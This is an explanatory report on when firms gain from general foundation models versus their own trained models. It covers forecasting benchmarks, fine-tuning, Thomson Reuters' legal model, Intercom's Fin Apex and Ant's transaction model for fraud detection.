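On two datasets in the last row, the general model moved ahead again once all the history was used, so it won on 18 of the 30 with full data. The margins vary widely. For hourly pedestrian counts, the best general model had an error of 0.38, compared with 1.29 for the best standard method. For the hospital data, exponential smoothing beat the general model, with an error of 0.83 against 1.22. Standard methods caught up early mostly on smooth series such as exchange rates, where the latest value is a good forecast.

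Jerome and Simon tried to predict in advance which group a series belongs to from its length, seasonality, noise and memory. They were right 40% of the time, while always guessing "never" would have been right 53% of the time. But on all ten datasets with fewer than 700 training observations and at least a little seasonality, no standard method beat the general model with less than 20% of the history, and often there was too little data to fit one. A standard method later overtook the general model on five of the ten. For short seasonal series, it therefore makes sense to start with a general model and repeat the comparison as data accumulate. In other cases, Jerome and Simon recommend a pilot on 5% to 10% of the data.

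Their design favours general models. They did not tune the standard methods, and they trained XGBoost on raw values, which prevents it from forecasting values above those in its training data. They also averaged each large collection of series into one. A firm with thousands of products would normally train one tree model on all of them, so that forecasts for slow sellers can draw on patterns from similar products.

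Iyer and Dabbeeru tested that approach in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026). They used public data from four retailers, split into nine datasets because they treated six product categories from one retailer, the Chicago chain Dominick's, separately. The models forecast sales of every item in every store, 8 weeks ahead on weekly data and 28 days ahead on daily data. They tuned LightGBM on each dataset and gave it the prices, promotions and events the retailer had already planned for the coming weeks. They ran the general models as published. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt received only past sales, but they also tested a version of TimesFM that estimates the effect of the retailer's plans with a simple linear model and then forecasts the rest.

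| Dataset | LightGBM with plan | TimesFM with plan | TimesFM | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominick's, analgesics | 0.702 | 0.723 | 0.804 | 0.846 |
| Dominick's, bottled juice | 0.581 | 0.673 | 0.791 | 0.802 |
| Dominick's, cheese | 0.532 | 0.612 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Dominick's, frozen entrees | 0.338 | 0.476 | 0.529 | 0.569 |
| Dominick's, soft drinks | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.909 | 0.976 |
| Dominick's, snack crackers | 0.778 | 0.855 | 1.079 | 2.316 |
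| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.691 | 0.722 |
| M5 (Walmart) | 0.697 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.184 |
| Corporación Favorita | 0.448 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.595 |

When the general models had only past sales, the bespoke trees beat both of them on every dataset, and LightGBM's error was 13% to 36% below TimesFM's. Giving TimesFM the plan narrowed the gap on eight of the nine datasets, where LightGBM still led by 3% to 29%. It reversed the gap on the ninth, Breakfast at the Frat, where TimesFM's error was 2% lower.

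The plan explains a good part of the trees' advantage, but not all. When Iyer and Dabbeeru removed the plan from LightGBM's inputs, its error for individual items in individual stores rose by 41% on Breakfast at the Frat and by less than 1% on M5. Yet M5 is one of the datasets where LightGBM's lead over TimesFM is largest. The lead there must come from something else, probably training on 30,490 related series, many of which have no sales on most days.

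Access to planned prices and promotions doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Timestral, which Mistral released in October 2026, takes them as direct inputs, but its error on the analgesics data was 13.9, about 20 times that of LightGBM, because a few extreme values dominated the average of its predicted range. To notice an error of that size before relying on the model, a firm would have to test it on its own products.

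Bespoke tree models are weaker at forecasting items they were not trained on. When researchers withheld a fifth of the items from training, LightGBM's forecasts came to only 66% to 93% of those items' actual sales. Most of the shortfall came from using the item's label as an input. Removing the label largely fixed the problem but made forecasts for familiar items somewhat worse. A general model that uses only recent sales does not depend on such labels.

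A retailer can also combine the two kinds of model. Iyer and Dabbeeru's most reliable forecast was the average of LightGBM and a neural network, both trained on the retailer's data. Adding TimesFM with the plan to that average lowered the error for individual items and stores on six of the nine datasets.

### Does fine-tuning improve forecasts?

Training a general model further on the firm's own series should combine the advantages of both kinds of model, but two papers from July 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether it does. Jerome and Simon found that further training rarely helps, whereas Laglil, Pracca and colleagues state in the abstract of *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* that it "consistently improves forecasting accuracy".

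Both papers tested full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which needs less computation. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two narrow matrices, so the model uses W + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, with the width of 8 that both papers chose, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Training fewer numbers reduces the risk of overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of a small dataset as if they were general patterns.

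| | Jerome and Simon | Laglil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 30 datasets, one series from each | 95 forecasting tasks drawn from 144,000 series |
| Models fine-tuned | Chronos-Bolt, Moirai | Chronos 2, TTM-R3 |
| Training steps | 50 to 300 | Up to 4,000 |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| LoRA's effect on small datasets | Up to 52% worse | Chronos 2 13% worse |
| LoRA's effect on larger datasets | Median over all datasets 0.6% better | Chronos 2 2% to 3% better |

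The two papers' results differ much less than their summaries do. In both, fine-tuning worsens predictions most on small datasets. Jerome and Simon found that LoRA fine-tuning was more than 5% better than the original model on 3 datasets and more than 5% worse on 11. Laglil and colleagues found that updating all of Chronos 2's weights increased its error in every dataset-size group, by 36% on small datasets. Updating all the weights of TTM-R3, a much smaller model, changed its error by little more than 1% in either direction.

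Laglil and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning "consistently" helps seems to rest on how they counted. They split their results into 15 combinations of industry and forecast length and compared the untouched model with three fine-tuned versions. At least one of the three beat the untouched Chronos 2 in ten combinations, and the untouched TTM-R3 in eleven. A firm cannot choose the best of three after seeing the outcome, so these counts overstate what it would gain. The gains for Chronos 2 are also in the error measure closest to its training objective, which scores the whole predicted range. When error was measured as an average percentage, fine-tuning with LoRA on all the training data made Chronos 2 worse in all three size groups.

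Part of the disagreement between the two papers remains unexplained. Jerome and Simon used a learning rate 50 times higher, so each step changed the weights more, and they trained on one series at a time even when its history was long. Either choice could have made fine-tuning look worse than it is with many related series. The papers also used different generations of models, and neither tested these factors separately. A firm can conclude from both papers that fine-tuning a forecaster on a short history is likely to make it less accurate, and that with plenty of data the improvement is a few per cent at best.

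### Results on text

Firms used to convert text into numbers for predictive models by counting words. The standard method, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one message and rare in the others. A pretrained language model can now convert the text without training on the firm's messages.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test this on tables that contain text. MulTaBench has 80 datasets in which free text or images appear beside ordinary columns. Qu and colleagues passed the text through a small pretrained language model with fixed weights, reduced each text column to 30 numbers and gave the result to Kumo Tabular. This combination ranked first of 26 entries, above every model that processes the raw text itself. A retailer with complaint emails could then get both parts of its churn model, the one for text and the one for the table, from someone else.

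In the other benchmark, STRABLE, the text consists of raw strings in ordinary table columns. Kumo Tabular came first among 94 combinations of text converter and predictor, and the choice of converter made little difference. When the target was a number, its median R² (the share of variation a model explains) varied by less than 0.01 across five converters, and it had the best median scores even with TF-IDF. A firm with such columns may therefore gain little from a large language model.

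Sorting messages into categories is a different task because the text is the only information available. A language model can do this from a written description of the categories, and adding a category takes one more sentence in the instructions. A bespoke classifier needs staff to label examples first, and again for each new category. As the title of *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* indicates, a firm can often do this work without sending its messages to a supplier. That result only compares general models with one another. Whether they also beat a classifier trained on the firm's own sorted messages depends on how many such messages exist and how unusual the categories are. A small trial can answer this only if the difference in accuracy is large. With 500 test messages and an accuracy near 90%, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points,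 so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

### How far the benchmarks carry over to a firm

Most benchmark datasets are public, and developers may have used some of them in pretraining. Laglil and colleagues note that Chronos 2 and TTM-R3 both trained on part of the collection used for testing. A general model would not have this advantage on a firm's private sales history. Tabular models trained only on artificial tables, such as Kumo Tabular and TabFM, avoid this problem.

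Business data also change over time, as in the car-wash example. Kumo Tabular's training tables contained no time order, but it came third on BeyondArena's 21 datasets that test prediction of later rows, 3 points behind the leader, TabPFN-3.5. Swapping in newer rows only partly corrects for drift, because the newest rows have no labels yet. If a customer counts as lost only after 20 weeks of reduced spending, the newest labeled rows are always at least 20 weeks old, whichever model the retailer uses.

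Tuning a bespoke model does not protect it from drift either. Iyer and Dabbeeru searched for better LightGBM settings in 557 runs and checked the promising ones on a later, held-out period. Improvement in the search period had a correlation of only 0.05 with improvement in the later one. Much of the gain from tuning may therefore be gone by the time the model is in use. LightGBM still beat the general models on periods outside the search, so its advantage in retail probably comes much more from the firm's data and plans than from careful tuning.

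Response time rules out general models for some tasks but not for most. On one high-end graphics processor, every size of Kumo Tabular predicts 1,000 rows in under four seconds. At that rate, scoring 400,000 customers takes less than half an hour, which is fast enough for a weekly campaign. But a card payment needs an answer at once. *TabPFN-3* reports response times below a second with a million labelled rows, if the processor stores about 7 gigabytes of results for each pass that it averages. A model of 100 small trees with four questions each needs 400 comparisons, which an ordinary processor completes in far less than a millisecond. A later section covers live tests that some payment companies have run of larger models they trained themselves.

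With stored results, updates also take more computation, because the processor has to work through the whole table again whenever the firm changes the labelled rows. A firm that wants to add each day's confirmed frauds to a table of a million payments has to repeat this every day.

Some decisions also have to come with reasons. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, an applicant whom a lender turns down has a right to know the specific reasons. For tree models, software can calculate quickly how much each feature moved a score. The usual measure is the Shapley value:

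contribution of a feature = average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known

With 20 features there are about a million combinations of known and unknown features, so in practice software uses a sample of them. Each sampled combination requires a new prediction, which is slow with a large network. According to *TabPFN-3*, storing the processed rows makes the calculation up to 120 times faster.

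When a lender uses in-context prediction, an applicant's score depends on the labelled rows in the request as well as on the applicant's own data. If the lender replaces last year's borrowers with this year's, the same application can get a different probability even though the model's weights have not changed. A lender that may have to defend a refusal later must keep the exact table it used that day. If it rents the model, it also needs the supplier to keep that version available.

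## What does adapting a general model with a firm's own data add?

Language models may gain more from a firm's own data than forecasting models do, because much of a firm's work depends on documents and habits that are not on the public internet. A general model may lack information about the firm's products, and even with that information it may write replies that no employee would send. In 2026 several companies published results showing how much their own data improved a general model and, in some cases, how long the improvement lasted.

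### Four ways to use a firm's data

Suppose the retailer wants a language model to answer customers' emails. The simplest method is in-context learning, which means including instructions and some good past replies in every request. Staff can set this up in an afternoon, but the retailer pays for the extra text each time. For illustration, 20 past replies of 500 tokens each add 10,000 tokens to a request, which costs $0.02 at $2 per million tokens. Over a million emails a year, that comes to $20,000, less any discount for repeated text. The examples also cover only a small part of what experienced staff know.

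Retrieval suits facts that change, such as the returns policy, because staff only have to update the document. It fails when the search misses the right passage, and sometimes even when the search finds it. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a legal model, describes two ways this second kind of failure happens. Legal documents often run to more than 50,000 tokens, so a model that fetches many of them runs out of room before it can write an answer. An authentic document can also mislead, because the text of a court ruling stays the same after a higher court overrules it.

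Fine-tuning changes how the model handles one kind of task, so that requests no longer need to include examples. The retailer would need perhaps a few thousand good replies and a modest amount of computing. Fine-tuning can also let a small model do a job that previously needed a large one. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, was spending $250,000 a month on a GPT model that summarised conversations. According to *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026), it replaced that model with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts, because a few thousand replies mention only part of a catalogue and the prices in them soon go out of date.

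Continued pre-training changes a model's knowledge of a whole field and takes billions of tokens of text. It has to be combined with post-training, because training on documents teaches a model to continue them, not to answer questions about them. *FEVO* (2025), a project on financial language models, uses continued pre-training to add financial knowledge, supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reason in structured steps, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train it to use the knowledge and reasoning together.

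| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | The response to one request | Extra tokens in every request | Too little room for what the model needs |
| Retrieval | The facts available for one request | A search system, current documents, extra tokens | The search misses a passage, or the model misuses it |
| Fine-tuning | Behaviour on one task | Good examples, some computing, a repeat for each new base model | Other skills decline |
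| Continued pre-training with post-training | Knowledge of a field, then behaviour | A large archive, expert feedback, a research team | Other skills decline unless training protects them |

### Why narrow training damages other skills

Training a model only on a firm's contracts can weaken its other skills, because all its skills share the same weights. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on contracts, regardless of any errors this causes elsewhere. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites research by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan which found that much of the lost ability was in following instructions. A legal model with this problem might know the law and still ignore a request to leave out one jurisdiction. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when the publisher Thomson Reuters first tried LoRA fine-tuning,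 the tasks it trained for improved while other abilities got worse.

Besides replaying general text, developers can limit the damage with model merging, which averages the weights from before and after training:

merged weights = α × weights after training + (1 − α) × weights before training

Merging the original and adapted models can help because gains and damage grow at different rates. If the old skills were close to their best before training, a small change in the weights hardly affects them. The damage grows roughly with the square of the change, while the gain in the new field grows roughly in proportion to the change. With α at 0.3, meaning that 30% of the change is applied, the merged model would keep about 30% of the gain and only 9% of the damage. Real models follow this pattern only loosely, so developers choose α by testing.

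### BloombergGPT and the case for not training

For several years, BloombergGPT was both the best-known example of a firm training its own language model and the main argument against doing so. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg described the model on 30 March 2023. They pretrained its 50 billion parameters from scratch, with a budget of 1.3 million graphics-processor hours. About half of the training text was financial, but Bloomberg's own news and analysis made up less than 1% of the total. BloombergGPT did better on financial tests than open general models of its time, including one more than three times its size.

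OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* In one test, which used linked questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly without being shown any examples, while BloombergGPT had answered 43%.

This result fitted what many in the field already believed. According to Kardos-Nyheim, whose start-up was working on legal AI at the time, the consensus in 2022 and 2023 was that general models would absorb professional work as they improved, so a small company should build software on top of someone else's model and wait.

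BloombergGPT is strong evidence against pretraining a smaller model from scratch on text that mostly resembles general models' training data. It provides less evidence about starting from a good general model, which firms could not easily do in early 2023 because open-weight models were much weaker. It also provides little evidence about payment companies that pretrain models on their own transaction records.

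### Thomson: a legal model on an open-weight base

Thomson Reuters mainly sells software and databases to lawyers, accountants and tax advisers. News makes up less than 10% of the company, its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, says in The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026). Its model Thomson went into use in August 2026. Chen and colleagues made it by retraining Qwen3.5-397B, which they consider broadly comparable to the best general models of November 2025. A team of at most 36 engineers and scientists took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5, using no more than 368 high-end processors at a time.

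The team first adjusted the model's values, editing its weights and training it on pairs of answers so that its responses on contested political topics would follow a published set of principles. The final version of this step took only about 210 processor-hours.

To add knowledge, the team next selected 200 billion tokens from a collection of more than 19 trillion. Roughly a third were company documents such as case law, regulations and news, another third were rewritten versions of those documents, and the rest was general text for replay.

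Chen and colleagues also tested how aggressively to train during continued pre-training. They varied the learning rate tenfold and the amount of text from 20 billion to 200 billion tokens, merged each result with the earlier weights in different proportions, and gave every version the same amount of post-training. Aggressive training followed by a merge that kept less of the new weights beat cautious training on both legal and general tests. Gentler methods, including LoRA and a lower learning rate, protected general skills but reduced the legal gains by a similar amount. After post-training, none of the gentler versions beat a model that had skipped continued pre-training.

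The last stage trained behaviour, first with preferred and rejected answers to the same question. The objective was

loss = −log σ(β × [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]) + α × imitation loss

Here h is the average, over the tokens of an answer, of log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model). σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the gap counts, and α (unrelated to the merging weight) weights the imitation loss, which rewards reproducing the preferred answer. The first term falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even while both become less likely. The imitation loss counters this. The team skipped a separate stage of ordinary supervised fine-tuning because it caused rapid forgetting even with varied data.

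In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model researched legal questions with the company's own search tools and received rewards for complete reports with accurate citations. During the first round for a smaller version of Thomson, the share of claims supported by their cited source rose from 47% to 65%, and the share with no citation fell from 13% to about 1%.

The final training run of the large model took about 88,000 processor-hours and cost under $450,000. Continued pre-training accounted for 41% of that time and reinforcement learning for most of the rest. The whole programme, including staff, legal experts, experiments and outside partners, cost about $40 million. Most of that paid for research and infrastructure that Thomson Reuters can reuse.

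### What Thomson gained, and from what

Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with its base model and other models on 24 groups of tests. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are general open-weight models released after Qwen3.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 is a general model that Anthropic sells through an interface.

| Tests | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
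| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 79.5 |
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 82.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 66.8 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 33.5 | 82.8 |

The overall average gives each group the same weight, so political neutrality alone accounts for 35% of Thomson's improvement over its base model. Neutrality matters to a company that owns a news agency, but it is not legal expertise. Without neutrality, Thomson's model averages 77.7 and its base 74.0, a gain of 3.7 points instead of 5.5.

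Chen and colleagues acknowledge forgetting only in coding. Most of it appeared in a test of command-line tasks, where the score fell from 54.0 to 48.3. The score for fixing bugs in real software projects barely changed. The team didn't set out to improve coding, but the loss could matter if the company wants Thomson to carry out longer tasks with general software tools.

A larger loss, in legal performance, occurred partway through training, and general tests did not reveal it. After the team adjusted the model's values, its average on 18 tests of general ability stayed within a point of where it started. But it scored 56.3 on a benchmark of long legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, compared with 70.6 for the original Qwen3.5. Its factuality score, which measures whether cited sources support the claims in a research report, fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on legal questions. Later training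 raised these scores to 85.7 and 0.83. A firm that skipped the later training and relied on the general tests would have released a worse legal assistant without knowing it.

Thomson's lead over general models in factuality seems to come from the company's databases rather than from training. Kardos-Nyheim emphasises that Thomson scored 0.83 in legal research when it could search those databases, while two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68 with the open web. But when Chen and colleagues gave every model the same legal tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 and the original Qwen3.5 scored 0.85. Training did improve completeness, the share of the necessary points that a report covers, from 0.82 to 0.87.

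A blind comparison by lawyers supports the same conclusion. Thirty-five attorney-editors wrote 3,035 questions and chose between Thomson's answer and that of one of five rival systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. They preferred Thomson in 53% to 62% of cases, depending on the rival, and the rival in 29% to 33%. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, and the rivals could search the web. On legal questions, the lawyers also preferred the full Thomson system to a version with only the news search, by 57% to 24%. That margin is about as large as Thomson's lead over the rivals on legal questions.

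Some of the gain from training may depend little on the company's archive. Mercor (2026), a company that sells training data to AI developers, used reinforcement learning on the same Qwen3.5 model and raised its score on 480 realistic office tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. Thomson's largest gain in law was on Harvey's benchmark, which also consists of long tasks, so practice at such tasks probably explains part of that gain. The archive did contribute, since the versions with strong continued pre-training and merging beat the version without continued pre-training.

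A firm can also get a similar improvement by paying for more computing each time it asks a question. Chen and colleagues had the original Qwen3.5 write three answers and then combine them in a fourth pass. It averaged 71.2 on four groups of tests, while Thomson averaged 71.9 with a single answer at about a quarter of the running cost. If one pass costs an illustrative $0.05, Thomson saves $0.15 per question. Those savings would cover the $450,000 final training run after 3 million questions, and the whole $40 million after about 267 million.

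This may be why Thomson Reuters uses the model where volume is high. Lorica reports that Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the requests in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. It mainly analyses documents in bulk, such as the contracts that lawyers review before a merger. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with smaller models, handle the rest.

### Fin Apex: training on whether the customer's problem was solved

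Intercom's AI agent, Fin, answers customers' questions for other businesses. Until early 2026, a general model from OpenAI or Anthropic wrote its answers. On 26 March 2026, Intercom announced a replacement, Fin Apex 1.0. VentureBeat reports that Intercom post-trained an open-weight model on years of its own customer-service data, with rewards that depended on whether an issue was really resolved. Intercom disclosed only that the base model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, told VentureBeat that "pre-training is kind of a commodity now".

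Apex resolved 73.1% of issues without a human. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. According to VentureBeat, Apex also cost about a fifth as much as using the leading general models directly.

The figures appear to come from Fin's live conversations. An Intercom post from 2 April, included in Daily AI News' *Never stop disrupting yourself*, mentions six months of production tests. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that nearly all English-language chat and email conversations ran on the new model by the launch. Neither Intercom's announcement nor VentureBeat's article gives the number of conversations in the comparison or explains how Intercom chose them.

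Chance is unlikely to explain the two-point lead. With about 4,000 conversations per model, a gap that size would be twice its standard error, and Fin resolves around two million a week. How Intercom selected the conversations matters more. Fin's average across customers at the time was 67%, lower than every general model's score in the comparison, so the test conversations were probably easier than average or came from businesses where Fin already did well.

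One large games company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when Intercom replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Apex. This increase overstates the effect of training on Intercom's data, because Sonnet 4.0 was older than any of the models in the comparison. A newer general model would probably have produced part of the improvement.

At a 67% resolution rate, two million resolved conversations a week imply about three million in total, so two extra percentage points would add roughly 60,000 resolutions a week. Intercom charges $0.99 for each, which comes to about $3.1 million a year. Its AI group has grown from about 6 to 60 people, whose pay would total $21.6 million a year at the $360,000 used earlier for one engineer. The group does more than build Apex, but the extra resolutions alone would not cover its salaries. The lower running cost and any new business the better service attracts would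 have to make up the difference. Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, and in June 2026 the business-software company Salesforce agreed to buy it for $3.6 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026).

### Composer 2 and C3 AI: learning to work with particular software

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released Composer 2 about a week before Apex. Lorica writes that Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, after testing candidates on their knowledge of coding and on Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained the model inside coding environments with tools much like those in its product. Public data already contain vast amounts of code, so Cursor's main contribution was probably practice with its own tools. Critics accused Cursor of playing down its use of an outside model. Cursor still offers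 other companies' models alongside Composer.

C3 AI, a maker of business software, writes its programs with a proprietary type system (a set of rules for describing data and operations) that does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, which let them look up these rules, general models passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools, which let a model run its code and correct it, raised the pass rate to around 60%, though a response took about two minutes.

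C3 AI trains its own model, Narwhal, for code that uses its type system, documentation and customer support. The rest of its platform can run on any supplier's model. For this kind of problem, a general model with good tools closed much of the gap without any training, so a firm should measure how well a general model performs with tools before paying for training. The main remaining advantage of training may be speed, which matters a good deal to a programmer waiting for an answer.

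### How long does the advantage last?

The objection to all these projects is that the next general model will erase the gain. BloombergGPT is the standard example, and Hebbia, which makes research software for investors, provides newer evidence. Hebbia tests each new model on its own financial questions. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 produced the largest accuracy gain its researchers had recorded, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). Anthropic sells that model and had an incentive to publicise the result, but Hebbia got the improvement without training anything.

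Fin's history also supports the objection. Its resolution rate was 23% at launch, and Anthropic reports 51% on Claude before any customisation. Nearly all of the rise to an average of 67% came while a general model was writing the answers, helped by Intercom's improvements to the software around it. Intercom then trained its own answering model, which added two percentage points over the best general alternatives.

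Thomson's advantage on legal tests had nearly vanished by the time the model went into use. Training lifted the base model's legal average by 5.1 points, to 78.4. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, two months before Thomson, and scored 78.1 without Thomson Reuters' training. Kimi K3 did better than Thomson on tax and journalism, which Thomson Reuters had also targeted. Even on Harvey's long legal tasks, where training had added 15 points, GLM-5.2 was about one point behind. The comparison also omits Claude Fable 5, which Hebbia was already testing in July.

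Apex's advantage probably lasted longer, because general models had almost stopped improving at its task. The newer GPT-5.4 resolved the same share of issues as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Better mathematical ability, for example, does not help a model explain how to reset a password. General models could still improve in ways that matter here, such as recognising when to hand a conversation to a person. Intercom's published comparisons do not include GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, a few weeks after Apex.

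Fin later rebuilt Apex 1.0 on a stronger base model with new post-training data, and reports that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions. Apex 1.0 had resolved 2.8% more issues than GPT-5.4, so if the two measures are comparable, a general model would now have to resolve about 12% more issues than GPT-5.4 to match Apex 2.0. Fin has published only one comparison with a newer general model. In that comparison, a separate Fin model that follows multi-step procedures achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that rebuilding on a newer base can preserve an advantage.

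Other companies rebuild as well. C3 AI has trained five generations of its model as better open-weight bases appeared, and Thomson Reuters has changed Thomson's base many times. Whether a rebuild pays depends on how long its advantage lasts:

months of advantage ≈ points gained from training / points that general models gain per month − months needed to rebuild

On the legal tests, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 scored 4.8 points above Qwen3.5, whose general ability roughly matched the best models of November 2025. At that rate of about 0.7 points a month, Thomson Reuters's 5.1-point advantage equalled a little over seven months of general progress. Development took three months, over a third of that time. If the company could rebuild within a month of a new base model's release, it would keep the advantage for about six months. This estimate assumes that training adds as much to a stronger base. That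 is unlikely for long legal tasks, where the newer general models had already caught up, and more plausible for knowledge found only in the company's archive. Kardos-Nyheim says the company has used less than 10% of its content for continued pre-training so far.

Firms that rebuild on a newer model discard the old weights but keep most of what they paid for. Thomson Reuters can reuse its selected documents, its lawyers' marking schemes and its tests with the next open-weight model, paying a few hundred thousand dollars for another training run. Smaller firms may not need to build their own training systems. Reddit trained a moderation model with Nova Forge, an Amazon service that supplies partly trained models and the computing to continue training them. The service cost $100,000 a year at launch. Firms that train this way depend on the supplier continuing to offer the service, as OpenAI's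 fine-tuning customers did.

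## Why do some large firms train their own foundation models?

Thomson Reuters, Fin and Cursor all started from a language model that another company had pretrained on text. Such a model is much less useful for detecting stolen cards, because the evidence lies in sequences of payments that no public dataset contains. Some banks, payment companies and online platforms therefore pretrain their own models on billions of records of customer activity. Teams across the firm then adapt this one model to fraud detection, credit scoring, estimates of lifetime value (the profit a customer will eventually bring) and payment routing (choosing the channel most likely to complete a payment).

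Some large firms train their own foundation models because they hope to avoid building and maintaining a separate model for every task. The card network Visa runs more than 100 machine-learning models on its payment data, according to *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025). Another reason is that labels are scarce. Most confirmed examples of fraud come from chargebacks, payments that a cardholder's bank reverses after a dispute, and these arrive late. A business in a new market soon has many payments but very few labels.

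### How a transaction model works

The payment company Ant International has published the most detailed evidence. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's full model, and *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), by the same team, explains how the model learns from payment histories.

The model processes a customer's payments much as a language model processes a text, with each payment in the place of a word. A payment has an amount, an age in days and fields such as the card, the device and the internet address. Software converts every field into a fixed pattern of 128 bits. The same card always produces the same pattern and a new card almost always produces a different one, so a switch of cards after a rejected payment is visible in the data without Ant having to maintain a list of all cards. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, condenses up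 to 300 past payments into 1,024 numbers. This part of the model has about 93 million weights.

Ant pretrained it on 24.5 million histories without any fraud labels. The training program splits each history into the oldest 60% of payments and the payments that followed. It reduces the later payments to a summary of 24 numbers, which cover amounts, timing and how often details such as the card or device changed. The network then has to match the older payments to the right summary among several candidates. The loss for one history is

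loss = −log [ exp(s_own / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ) ]

where s_own is the similarity between the older payments and the customer's own summary, s_j is the similarity to candidate j, and the sum runs over all candidates, including the right one. The constant τ, which Ant set to 0.2, controls how strongly differences count. If the right summary has a similarity of 0.8 and three wrong ones have 0.4, the network gives the right one a probability of 71%, and the loss is 0.34.

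If the wrong candidates come from random customers, the network can often succeed just by distinguishing a history of three payments from one of 300, which reveals little about fraud. Ant therefore uses candidates with a similar number of payments, similar amounts and similar timing. In a test on one business, where the fine-tuned model could act on only 0.5% of payments, it caught 24.6% of fraud with matched candidates and 5.6% with random ones. Ant uses this limit because every intervention inconveniences honest customers.

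To fine-tune, each business takes a copy of the pretrained network, adds a new final part that outputs the probability of fraud, and trains all the weights on its own labels. Ant still has a model for each business, but it pretrains only once.

The full Antom model combines payment histories with a table of features about the current payment and a graph that links users to one another. It has about 6.9 billion weights and uses 1.7 billion of them for any one task. In an offline test, the payment histories alone caught 4.3% of fraud within the 0.5% limit, the table alone caught 0.3% and the graph alone caught 0.7%. All three together caught 10.1%.

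### Ant's online test

Between 8 June and 14 October 2026, Ant randomly assigned 28.2 million payments, 30% of its platform's traffic, to one of three systems. These included XGBoost, which Ant refits regularly, and a newer neural network for tables, similar in style to the published model SAINT. The chargeback rate is the value of disputed payments divided by the value of successful ones, and the loss rate counts the losses that remained after Ant won some of those disputes.

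| System | Payments | Chargeback rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 9.06 million | baseline | baseline |
| SAINT-style network | 10.56 million | 13.21% lower | 18.18% lower |
| Ant's foundation model | 8.58 million | 37.74% lower | 37.88% lower |

The foundation model's loss rate was 24.07% lower than the SAINT-style network's. This comparison is a fairer measure of what pretraining and payment histories added, because Ant could already get part of the gain over XGBoost from its existing neural network.

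Ant cannot check whether a blocked payment would have led to a chargeback, so for eight weeks it had all three systems score card payments from a group of smaller merchants without acting on the scores. The 0.5% of payments that the foundation model scored highest included 29.8% of the payments that turned out to be risky, compared with 16.5% for the SAINT-style network and 7.4% for XGBoost. Over the next ten weeks, each system acted on its own scores, and the foundation model's chargeback rate was 28.3% lower than XGBoost's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.7% to 42.4%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Ant published no interval for the 37.88% figure.

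Ant also counted only losses reported by 25 October, 11 days after the last payment in the test. Among its payments from April and May, about 64% of the chargebacks recorded by late October had arrived within 30 days and 85% within 60, so many losses from the last weeks of the test were missing. This affects all three systems, and would bias the comparison only if one of them was better at stopping the kinds of fraud that are reported quickly.

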